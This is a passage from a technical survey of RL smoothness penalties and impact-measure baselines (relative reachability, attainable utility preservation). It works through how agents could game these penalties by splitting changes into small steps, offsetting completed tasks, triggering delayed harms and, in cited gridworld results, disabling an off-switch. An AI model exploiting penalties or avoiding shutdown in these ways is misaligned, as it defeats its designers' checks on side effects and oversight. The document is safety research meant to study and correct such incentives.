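$$\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2,\quad \lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\rVert^2,\quad \lVert a_t - 3a_{t-1} + 3a_{t-2} - a_{t-3}\rVert^2$$

The first, second and third differences between successive actions correspond to velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A valve that opens at constant speed has no acceleration or jerk except when it starts and stops. The acceleration penalty on the 10-point change therefore totals 200 for a single jump, 2 for ten steps and 0.02 for a hundred. The jerk penalty totals 600, 4 and 0.04 for the same three cases. Both penalties create an even stronger incentive to split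 the change than the ordinary squared penalty does.

Ahmed and colleagues trained PPO agents on four simulated tasks, with five runs for each penalty. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the variability of jerk fell from 6.8 without a penalty to 2.8 with the velocity penalty, 1.7 with the acceleration penalty and 1.4 with the jerk penalty. Average reward also fell, from 1,052 to 990, 937 and 725 in the same order. On a lunar-landing task, the jerk penalty gave the smoothest actions and a slightly higher reward (230) than no penalty (204), though reward varied between runs by far more than this difference.

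They conclude that the jerk penalty offers the best trade-off, but the comparison favours it in two ways. They measured smoothness by jerk, which this penalty minimizes. They also gave all three penalties a weight of 0.1, which does not make them equally strong. If the actions jitter independently with variance σ², the expected penalties are 2σ², 6σ² and 20σ², so the jerk penalty is ten times as large as the velocity penalty for the same jitter.

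*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest reason for tolerating steady change. CAPS penalizes a car equally for a zigzag and for a turn in one direction if the steering changes by equal amounts. The paper's alternative, Grad-CAPS, penalizes the difference between successive changes, then scales the penalty down when the action has moved a long way. Under the basic version of this scaling, a change of +15 followed by −10 gets a penalty of 5, while +15 followed by +10 gets 0.2. This is sensible for steering but backwards for drift, since the zigzag ends 5 units from its start and the sequence with the lower penalty ends 25 units away.

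Because CAPS resists all change in the action, it can make an agent worse at following a moving target. In a toy task of following a cosine wave, the CAPS agent had the smoothest actions of the three agents tested but followed the wave worst, scoring −20.7, compared with −16.6 for the unsmoothed agent and −14.2 for the Grad-CAPS agent.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Athena-WBC*, with an 80 kg humanoid robot that imitates recorded human movements. Even when the team trained only on the failures, the robot still couldn't perform some feasible but very dynamic movements. They attribute part of this to standard penalties on effort and rapid changes in action, which discourage the forceful corrections that such movements need. A robot that is losing its balance doesn't have time to spread a correction over many small steps to reduce the penalty. Their specialist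 controller for these movements removes those penalties from the reward but keeps the ones for exceeding physical limits.

### Saturating penalties in practice

A recent example of a saturating penalty comes from Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach targets under lunar gravity. Its average position error on easy terrain was 3.2 cm. For each joint, the reward includes a bonus proportional to

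$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|a_t - a_{t-1}|}{0.25}\right)$$

The robot earns the largest bonus when the command does not change, and it loses more of the bonus as the change grows. For a change of one unit, about 14 degrees for a leg joint, it loses 0.98 of a full bonus if it makes the change in one step, 3.3 bonuses over ten steps and 3.9 over a hundred. Taken alone, the term therefore rewards making a change in one step more than splitting it up.

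Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chose this shape to keep every reward term positive, for a reason unrelated to splitting. The training method enforces safety limits by scaling down the whole reward when the robot breaks one. This would also shrink an ordinary negative penalty, so jerky movement would be penalised less just when the robot was already violating a limit. The reward also favours low power use, and the method limits joint speed, so the shape of one term does not show that the trained robot prefers to jump.

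Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that saturation was a practical drawback of the original L2C2 method. The method compared the policy's action distributions in neighbouring states by the Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1. Once two distributions barely overlap, moving them slightly closer hardly changes the distance, so training gets almost no signal to correct the largest jumps in action.

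The squared form of this measure also gives a small total penalty for very gradual change. For a normally distributed action with a suitable fixed spread, the penalty for a step of size *x* is 1 − e^(−*x*²). The total penalty for the 10-point change is then about 1 in a single jump, 6.3 in ten equal steps and about 1 in a hundred.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka replaced the Hellinger distance with KL divergence, which has no upper bound, and made two other changes. In 20 runs on each of three simulated tasks with two algorithms, the new version produced smoother actions in every case. In several cases, the actions became smoother even as their magnitude, measured as squared distance from zero, grew.

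### What the smoothness score measures

The roughness figures above for CAPS and for Ahn and colleagues come from a measure that researchers call the *smoothness score*, although a lower score means smoother actions. Mysore and colleagues proposed it, and *POISE* (2026) gives a version for an episode of *T* steps:

$$\text{sm} = \frac{2}{T^2}\sum_{f} f\,|\hat{a}_f|$$

A Fourier transform breaks the sequence of actions into waves, and |â_f| is the strength of the wave that completes *f* cycles per episode. The factor *f* gives faster waves more weight and excludes the constant level of the action (*f* = 0). This suits the score's purpose of detecting the rapid oscillation that heats motors and wears out gears.

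A slow, steady ramp can score well on this measure. Under the *POISE* formula, an action that rises by 10 units over a 1,000-step episode scores about 1.9, while an action that jitters randomly around its starting value with a standard deviation of 1 scores about 7.0. The drifting controller looks almost four times as smooth, and it would have to drift by nearly 38 units to score as badly. This advantage depends on episode length, because the jitter score grows with √*T* while the ramp's score stays the same. Over 100 steps, the two scores are about equal.

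The score also doesn't separate gradual drift from a sudden move. A single 10-unit jump halfway through the episode scores 1.9, the same as the ramp. The Fourier transform treats the episode as a repeating cycle, so the ramp in effect jumps back to its starting value at the end, and that jump counts toward the score.

*POISE* itself reduced the score by a factor of 5.9 on average across six simulated tasks with one algorithm. Average reward rose 14% on one task, fell 11% on another, and showed no clear difference on the other four. Its penalty acts on the network that estimates future reward. For a given curvature of that estimate, the penalty grows with the square of how far the best action moves between successive states, so it too penalizes slow change only lightly.

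These methods can still reduce oscillation. Mysore and colleagues, for example, succeeded in keeping a drone's motors from overheating. But a good smoothness score is not evidence that a controller has stayed near its starting behaviour.

### Charging for distance from a fixed action

A designer who wants the valve to stay near 40% can penalize its distance from 40% at every command. Keeping the valve at 50% then adds 10 penalty points per command, or 2,880 over a day. The absolute per-step penalty adds only 10 points in total for the move from 40% to 50%.

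Splitting the change reduces the penalty only during the transition. Over the first 100 commands, a valve that jumps to 50% immediately accumulates a penalty of 1,000, while one that gets there gradually accumulates 505 because it spends more of that time close to 40%. After that, both accumulate 10 per command, so a gain of 0.01 per command never offsets this penalty, although it eventually offsets every per-step penalty in the table.

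A squared distance penalty lets the valve move but gives it a stopping point. If each point of extra opening is worth *g* per command and the penalty at distance *x* is λ*x*², the best distance is *g*/(2λ). With *g* = 1 and λ = 0.05, the valve settles 10 points from home. Under a per-step penalty, the same steady incentive would eventually take it to the end of its range.

In a similar case, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues combined the smoothness bonus with a limit of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) on how far each leg joint could move from a fixed default pose. When a joint went beyond the limit, the robot had up to a 25% chance of losing all further reward. In 5,000 simulated ten-second episodes, the robot exceeded the limit 6.45% of the time. A robot trained with the smoothness bonus but without the limit exceeded it 52.91% of the time. Rewarding small changes therefore failed to keep the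 joints near the default pose, although this was not a test of slow drift, because legs swing as a robot walks.

The limit on the pose has a threshold, like the penalty that let the valve travel any distance without being penalized. Small steps can't get around the limit, because it applies to the distance from a fixed pose. The threshold also eases the main drawback of penalizing distance, which is that the agent is penalized even when it has a good reason to be away. A valve that needs to stand at 90% on a hot day would incur a penalty of 50 points per command under the plain distance penalty. The designer can reduce that penalty by exempting a band around the home position, but the valve can then drift anywhere within the band.

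## The baseline of an impact penalty: starting state, inaction or previous step

Choosing a baseline for an impact penalty is harder than choosing one for a valve setting. A designer can penalize a valve's distance from 40% open because that setting is easy to specify and stays the same. The state of the world is harder to specify, and it changes whether or not the agent acts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines. Let *s*₀ be the starting state, *s*ₜ the state after *t* steps and *I*(*s*) the state that would follow *s* if the agent did nothing for one step. The baselines are then

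$$b_t = s_0 \;\text{(starting state)}, \qquad b_t = I^t(s_0) \;\text{(inaction)}, \qquad b_t = I(s_{t-1}) \;\text{(stepwise inaction)}$$

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as the agent first found it, and it stays fixed. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted, so it changes as the world does but includes none of the agent's effects. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action, so it also includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

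*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and points out that each baseline rests on a different assumption. Penalizing change from the starting state makes sense if the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline makes sense if ongoing processes, such as people going about their work, would put it in order, and the stepwise baseline makes sense if those processes keep adapting to what the agent does.

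### A tank drained one litre at a time

Suppose a sealed tank holds 100 litres and an agent drains one litre per step. The distance *d* is the difference in litres between the actual tank and the baseline tank, and the designer tolerates up to two litres.

Under the starting-state baseline, the difference is three litres after the third step, so the agent exceeds the tolerance at that step. The inaction baseline gives the same result, because the sealed tank would still hold 100 litres if the agent had never touched it. Under the stepwise baseline, the difference is always one litre, so the agent can empty the tank without ever exceeding the tolerance. When it removes the fiftieth litre, for example, the penalty compares a tank holding 50 litres with one holding 51.

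Applying the tolerance to the sum of the stepwise differences fixes this. The sum reaches three litres at the third step, so a two-litre tolerance stops the agent at the same point as the starting-state baseline. So the stepwise baseline fails here because the designer applies the tolerance to each step separately, as in the thresholded penalty for the valve.

Now suppose the tank leaks one litre per step into a flower bed that a gardener wants to keep watered. Under the starting-state baseline, an agent that does nothing exceeds the tolerance at the third step. The agent has to plug the leak or top up the tank to stay within it. Krakovna and colleagues call it *interference* when a penalty gives the agent a reason to stop changes it did not cause. The other two baselines include the leak, so an idle agent incurs no penalty under either.

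The opposite problem appears when the task requires the change. Suppose the tank is sealed again and the agent earns a reward for emptying it so that workers can repair a crack. The empty tank is 100 litres away from both the starting state and the inaction baseline, so under either baseline the agent incurs 100 penalty points on every step the tank stays empty. If 200 steps remain, leaving it empty adds 20,000 points, while refilling it at one litre per step adds 4,950. The agent therefore has an incentive to collect its reward and then refill the tank before anyone can repair it, which is called *offsetting*. Under the stepwise baseline, leaving the tank empty adds no further penalty, and refilling it would add 100 points.

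The table gives the difference in litres at the current step for each case:

| Situation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tank; the agent has drained 3 litres | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaking tank; the agent has done nothing for 3 steps | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking tank; the agent has also drained 1 litre per step for 3 steps | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Sealed tank; the agent emptied it earlier and is now waiting | 100 | 100 | 0 |

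With the inaction baseline, the measured difference can also shrink over time while the harm remains. If the agent drains the leaking tank as fast as it leaks, the tank is empty after 50 steps and the difference is 50 litres. But the baseline tank keeps leaking, and by step 100 both tanks are empty. The difference is then zero, although the gardener has lost 50 litres of water.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

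Litres work for a tank, but a general penalty needs a measure that also applies to other kinds of change. Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent has made impossible. They define the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γᵣ is 1, reachability is just the highest probability of ever getting there. The simplest penalty is *unreachability*, 1 − R(sₜ; bₜ), which grows as the baseline becomes harder to return to. With no discounting, it hits its maximum of 1 as soon as return is impossible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

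*Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the penalty with two vases, which have four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four states while both vases are intact, two after it breaks one vase, and one after it breaks both. Relative to the starting state, the penalty is the fraction of states the agent can no longer reach, which is 1/2 for one broken vase and 3/4 for two.

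The stepwise penalties are 1/2 for the first vase and 1/4 for the second, which also add up to 3/4. In a deterministic world that doesn't change by itself, and without discounting, the set of reachable states can only shrink, so the stepwise losses always add up to the total loss since the start. The agent then gains nothing by splitting a harmful change into smaller steps, unless the designer leaves small losses unpenalized. In the tank example, an agent that can drain water but not replace it loses one of 101 whole-litre levels with each litre it drains. The penalty is 1/101 per litre and 100/101 for the whole tank.

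But if the agent can refill the tank, undiscounted relative reachability is zero throughout. A Future of Life Institute post (2018) acknowledges this kind of gap, in that people may care about some effects that do not reduce future options.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for an action is the change in how well the agent could pursue them:

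$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the largest discounted total of auxiliary reward *i* that the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The comparison with ∅ builds the stepwise baseline into the formula. The agent then maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

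The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect in one test. They argue that this works because a single event tends to help or hinder many goals. Breaking expensive factory equipment, for example, hinders every goal that needs it.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If someone would switch the agent off when it does nothing, avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can do, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding it.

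Measuring from the starting state has some theoretical support. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) proves that an agent that keeps the starting state reachable can reduce the best achievable value under the designer's true reward by only a bounded amount. But irreversible processes often make the starting state unreachable, whatever the agent does. Estimating reachability also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states.

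### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and distance measure, with 20 random seeds. For each combination they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A score of 1 means the intended behaviour and 0 means the harmful one. Because they kept the best weight for each combination, a score of 0 is strong evidence of a design fault, but a score of 1 may partly reflect the tuning.

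In the *sushi* world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps with or without knocking the dish off the belt. This tests for interference, since the person eating the sushi is an irreversible change that the agent did not cause.

The *vase* world also has a conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the 20-step episode then continues. The agent should leave the vase alone after that, but a penalty for differing from a world where the vase breaks gives it a reason to put the vase back.

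In the *box* world, from an earlier set of safety tests, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side, where the agent can still move it.

| World | Score without a penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Relative reachability and AUP interfere | No interference | No interference |
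| Vase | 0.98 | No offsetting | Most versions offset | No offsetting |
| Box | 0 | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

In the sushi world, relative reachability and AUP with the starting-state baseline scored 0, well below the agent with no penalty. Unreachability did not have this effect, but only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1 and could not influence its choices.

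In the vase world, five of the eight penalties tested with the inaction baseline led to offsetting, and a sixth sometimes did. The other two, the undiscounted versions of unreachability and of loss-only relative reachability, never did. Neither penalizes reversible changes, so taking the vase off the belt left nothing to offset. Here too, the agent without a penalty behaved almost perfectly, so the penalty caused the harm.

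In the box world, the relative reachability and AUP penalties raised the score from 0 to nearly 1 with all three baselines. Unreachability failed with all three because both routes incurred the maximum penalty. Moving the box in either direction was irreversible, since the agent ended up on the other side of it.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar comparison across five gridworlds. AUP with the stepwise baseline and a model of the future avoided the side effect in all five. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues, using the inaction baseline, also found that the agent disabled an off-switch under several loss-only penalties,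 but not under penalties that counted both gains and losses.

This is early evidence from toy problems. To predict what would happen if they did nothing, the stepwise agents used a perfect simulator, which a robot in a real building would not have. The tests also don't cover cumulative drift. The harm in each world is a single event, such as a broken vase or a stuck box, and Turner and colleagues' episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The stepwise baseline's good results in these tests are therefore no evidence that it would protect the tank.

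### Does dividing an action lower the AUP penalty?

Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, gives a general argument that it does not. Take a plan with *n* steps, and let *U*ᵢ(*k*) be how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal *i* if it carried out the first *k* steps and then waited until the plan's end. Step *k* incurs a penalty of |*U*ᵢ(*k*) − *U*ᵢ(*k* − 1)|, summed over the goals. By the triangle inequality,

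$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} |U_i(k) - U_i(k-1)| \;\ge\; |U_i(n) - U_i(0)|$$

The right-hand side is the penalty for doing the whole plan as a single action. Splitting the plan into smaller steps can therefore raise the total penalty but never lower it. Since every term is zero or positive, an agent also can't reduce the total by offsetting its earlier actions. The same post adds an impact budget that limits how much of this penalty an agent can incur.

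Scaling can strengthen the effect. Suppose that a tank holds 100 litres of water, that the value of every auxiliary goal is proportional to the water left, and that each step's penalty is divided by the current value, as in *Conservative Agency*. Draining the tank in one action gives a penalty of 100/100 = 1. Draining it one litre at a time gives a total penalty of 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/1, or about 5.2, because each litre is a larger share of the remaining water than the one before.

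Unfortunately, the argument also implies that the penalty shifts from measuring displacement to measuring path length as actions become finer. Suppose one action is "drain the tank, flush the pipes with the water and refill it". This single action incurs no penalty, since the tank is full before and after. If it is split into 200 separate one-litre actions, the penalty before scaling is 200 litres' worth of lost and regained ability.

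Critics replied that the safety of AUP then depends on how coarse the agent's actions are. Within a single large enough action, an agent could do serious damage and then restore its auxiliary abilities, incurring no penalty. A proof that AUP is safe would therefore need to assume a limit on the size of actions. One answer is that the penalty approximates a quantity measured along the whole path, and that a robot's real commands are fine enough for the approximation to be good. That is plausible for motor commands, but less so for an agent that can run a long program as a single action.

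*Towards a New Impact Measure* leaves open whether the penalty should depend on how finely the designer divides actions. Penalizing only the difference the whole plan makes would reduce this dependence. But it would also make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time, so the agent might judge a plan best at the start and then abandon it halfway through.

The inequality also requires each comparison to begin where the previous one ended. This holds in the 2018 version because consecutive comparisons share an imagined future, in which the agent stops after step *k* and waits. The formula in *Conservative Agency* extends only one step ahead, so this fails when the world keeps changing by itself.

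### Delayed effects

An agent can exploit the one-step comparison without draining any water itself. Suppose it loosens a plug, and the tank then leaks one litre per step. On the first step, the actual tank has 99 litres and the baseline tank has 100, so the difference is one. From then on, the baseline starts from a tank whose plug is already loose, so both tanks leak equally and the difference is zero. The tank empties over 100 steps, but the total penalty is one litre.

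Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. By the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Their remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. They then compare the two simulated futures using a discounted average over all later times:

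$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

where *V* is the reachability or goal value of a state. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which is simpler but misses any effect that comes after it. If the comparison looks 100 steps ahead, loosening the plug costs 100 litres at once, because one tank will be empty and the other full.

Suppose an agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, and it has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The one-step penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, whereas the penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. Turner and colleagues'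 version without a model of the future failed the off-switch test for this reason. It left the switch alone only when they set λ above 1, and at that weight it also never finished a task by reaching the goal.

A penalty that uses the stepwise baseline may also miss effects that an agent brings about through people or a second agent, as a comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* points out.

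### Closing a door one has opened

Designers sometimes want offsetting. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

If the penalty counts both gains and losses, closing a tap can even increase the total penalty. Suppose an agent opens a tap on the 100-litre tank to fill a one-litre bottle, and the tap will run until someone closes it. Opening it adds 100 to the penalty, since the rollout ends with an empty tank. Closing it one step later saves 99 litres that would otherwise drain away, which adds another 99. The agent's total is therefore 199 if it closes the tap after using one litre, but only 100 if it lets the tank empty.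 Under a loss-only penalty, the total is 100 in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to close the tap.

The inaction baseline handles this case well, because closing the tap keeps the difference at one litre, but it also makes the agent refill the tank that the workers need empty. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two by whether an effect is a means to the task or its purpose. The agent should close a door it opened to go shopping, but it should not break a vase it saved on a conveyor belt, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. They suggest using a causal model of the environment to make this distinction, but this works most clearly for tasks with a definite goal state.

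Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), favour allowing offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. For the tank, this would mean rewarding the agent on each step that the tank stays empty. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the refill may also make the agent ignore other harms, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that an agent still receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues also replace the penalty with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, and warn that this can itself create an incentive to interfere.

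*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and the inaction baseline restarts with each plan. Closing the door then counts in the agent's favour if it happens within the same plan, and the agent has no incentive to undo changes from long ago, which other people may have come to rely on. However, drift can still accumulate because the baseline moves with each new plan. With a plan length of ten steps and a tolerance of two litres per plan, an agent can empty the tank in 500 steps instead of 100.

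Another approach penalizes the change in distance from the baseline. Griffin and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, prove that the size of such a penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the penalty for one step as γ*d*ₜ₊₁ − *d*ₜ, where *d*ₜ is the distance at step *t*. When the agent adds these up with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

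$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\big) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

Without discounting, each litre drained adds one point to the penalty and each litre restored removes one. The total is the same whether or not the agent splits a change into smaller steps or takes a detour. This solves the problem of small steps if the baseline is the starting state. But it brings back the incentive to refill the tank after the task, and it doesn't count harm that the agent causes and repairs before the end. The penalty also weakens with time when γ is below 1. With γ at 0.98, a final difference of 100 litres adds about 13 points after 100 steps and 0.004 after 500, and the penalty tends to zero for an agent that never stops.

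### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for tasks that need continuous control. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing, so the stepwise baseline is a crash at almost every moment. The inaction baseline may be no better, since an agent that takes over from a human driver starts in a moving car.

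Driving on a winding road illustrates two consequences of this. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash that serves as its baseline. AUP also overcounts impact, because each turn of the wheel prevents a crash that would have ruled out most other goals, and so counts as a large impact. On a road with 50 bends, the agent incurs this penalty 50 times, although it delivers the car undamaged. Relative reachability does not overcount, because steering only preserves options, but it also fails to penalize the spilled coffee.

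Measuring path length causes overcounting. Suppose rain adds one litre per step to a half-full tank, and the agent releases one litre per step to hold the level at 50 litres. After 100 steps the level is unchanged, so the starting-state difference is zero. But the stepwise differences add up to 100 litres, the same as for an agent that emptied a full tank. A limit on their sum would eventually stop the agent from doing routine maintenance.

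Turner saw a milder effect in a gridworld where the agent had to cross the path of a moving dog. The AUP agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross. A comparison that assumes the agent stops right after each action would have counted a collision with the dog, even though the agent intended to keep walking. Lindner and colleagues describe the same fault with a jumping robot, where the rollout includes the jump but not the planned landing. They propose running the rollout with the agent's current policy instead of inaction.

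In a chaotic environment, where small actions lead to very different futures, every action takes the world far from both inaction baselines. The penalty may then stop the agent from acting at all. If the designer lowers λ enough to let it act, the penalty becomes too weak to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than two specific futures. This would average out disturbances the agent did not cause, such as the weather, but they knew of no working implementation in 2021.

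A designer can also replace inaction with a default behaviour that is known to be safe. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, though they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy:

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(X_t; a, a')$$

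Here *Y* is the outcome, *HR* is the rate of harm in situation *X*ₜ from taking action *a* instead of the reference action *a*′, and β is the weight given to harm. In medicine, the reference might be a less invasive treatment than surgery. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from Kosoy, in which the reference is an agent that always delegates to a human. Kosoy's reference is a level of performance, whereas the baselines above are states from which to measure change.

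### Stepwise baselines in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a gridworld based on a Chinese story about a boy who breaks a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent receives 1 point for reaching a goal and −0.01 for each step, and it can smash vats in its way. The penalty resembles AUP with random auxiliary goals, but it counts only losses.

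With an empty vat on the shortest route, 3.8% of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% survived with it. When the vat had a person inside, the penalty alone preserved 99.7% of the vats, but the agent rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. If the agent does nothing, the person stays in the vat, so a penalty measured from inaction does not penalize the agent for failing to help. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for improving the other person's situation, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. Their worlds contained no off-switch, so they did not test the loss-only penalty in the setting where Turner and colleagues' version had failed.

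*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents. The penalty compares each proposed action with a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing.

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't observe the full state of the world. The penalty compares what the agent believes after its action with what it would have believed after doing nothing for that one step. Nayebi also tracks gradual loss of human control separately, using a meter that runs from 0 to 1:

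$$L_{t+1} = \min\{1,\; L_t + \eta(a_t) + \xi_t\}$$

Each action *a*ₜ adds to the meter a risk η that the designer assigns to it, plus random noise ξ. Unlike the stepwise baseline, the meter carries over what earlier actions added. But the agent receives no reward or penalty for the meter's reading, because Nayebi uses the meter only to prove a bound on the loss of control. If the agent commits no other safety failure in *T* rounds, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level *x* is at most exp(−*x*²/2*T*). This bound is very weak over long runs. For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, it is 99.6%.

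## Robot commands measured from the last position or from a fixed frame

Fixed and moving reference points are easier to compare on a robot arm than on the state of the world, because the arm's final position is easy to measure. Most learned controllers for arms output target positions, which a faster conventional controller turns into motor forces. The network typically computes a short sequence of targets from one set of camera images, and the arm carries out some or all of it before the network computes the next sequence.

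Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, distinguish three ways to express the same target. If *p*\*ₕ is target number *h* in a plan made at step *t*, and *p*ₜ is the arm's position at that step, the command is

$$a_h = p^\star_h - \bar{p}_h, \qquad \bar{p}_h = \begin{cases} p_{t+h-1} & \text{delta} \\ p_t & \text{relative} \\ 0 & \text{absolute} \end{cases}$$

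A *delta* command is an increment from the position the arm has just reached. A *relative* command is an offset from where the arm stood when the network made the plan, so every command in the plan shares one reference point. An *absolute* command is a position in a frame fixed to the robot's base.

### An arm that stops one millimetre short

Suppose a robot arm has to move 500 mm in 50 commands of 10 mm each, without a camera to correct it, and stops 1 mm short of every target. With delta commands, which are measured from where the arm last stopped, it advances 9 mm each time and ends at 450 mm, an error of 50 mm.

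With absolute commands, the targets are at 10 mm, 20 mm and so on. The arm stops at 9 mm, then has 11 mm to cover and stops at 19 mm. It ends at 499 mm because each move makes up for the previous shortfall, so only the last shortfall remains. With relative commands in plans of ten commands each, the arm loses 1 mm per plan and ends 5 mm short.

*PolicyIK* (2026), a method for positioning arms precisely, adds each increment to the last commanded position rather than the measured one. Gravity makes an arm settle slightly away from its commanded position, so if increments started from the measured position, repeated commands to stay still could let the arm sag further each time. Adding to the last command lets the network build up the offset that holds the arm in place.

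*Mobile ALOHA* (2024) shows how large the error can get when a robot replays recorded commands. A wheeled robot replayed a six-second recording 20 times, each time turning around and then tapping a sheet of paper. Every tap landed to the left of the original, by roughly 10 cm on average, and the taps spread along a line of about 20 cm. A trained network that used camera images could correct such errors.

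Visual feedback does not always work so well. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tested two networks with imprecise vision on putting a peg in a hole. One always gives the same output for the same input, and it moved steadily towards a slightly wrong spot and kept repeating the same approach. The other draws its actions partly at random, and its small random errors built up into drift.

Replanning can also help. In a reaching test with a humanoid robot, *HERO* (2026) found that the error levelled off at a lower value when the robot replanned from fresh position estimates than when it kept its original plan. Updating the reference point helps here because the goal stays fixed.

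### Why a cap on each delta does not limit reach

As with the hotel valve, a cap on each step only slows the arm down. At ten commands a second of at most 10 mm each, it can still cross an 800 mm table in eight seconds. Keeping it within part of the table takes a second limit:

$$x^\star = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \mathrm{clip}(a_t, -\Delta, \Delta),\; x_{\min},\; x_{\max}\big)$$

Here clip replaces a value outside the given range with the nearest value inside it. The inner clip caps the increment *a*ₜ at Δ, which limits speed. The outer clip keeps the target between two positions in the base frame, which limits reach.

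*An Agnostic End-Effector Alignment Controller for Robust Assembly of Modular Space Robots* (2025) describes a controller that relies on small steps adding up. It moves one robot module towards another in steps of limited size until the measured error falls below a threshold. The limit on step size determines how fast the arm moves but does not restrict the total distance it covers.

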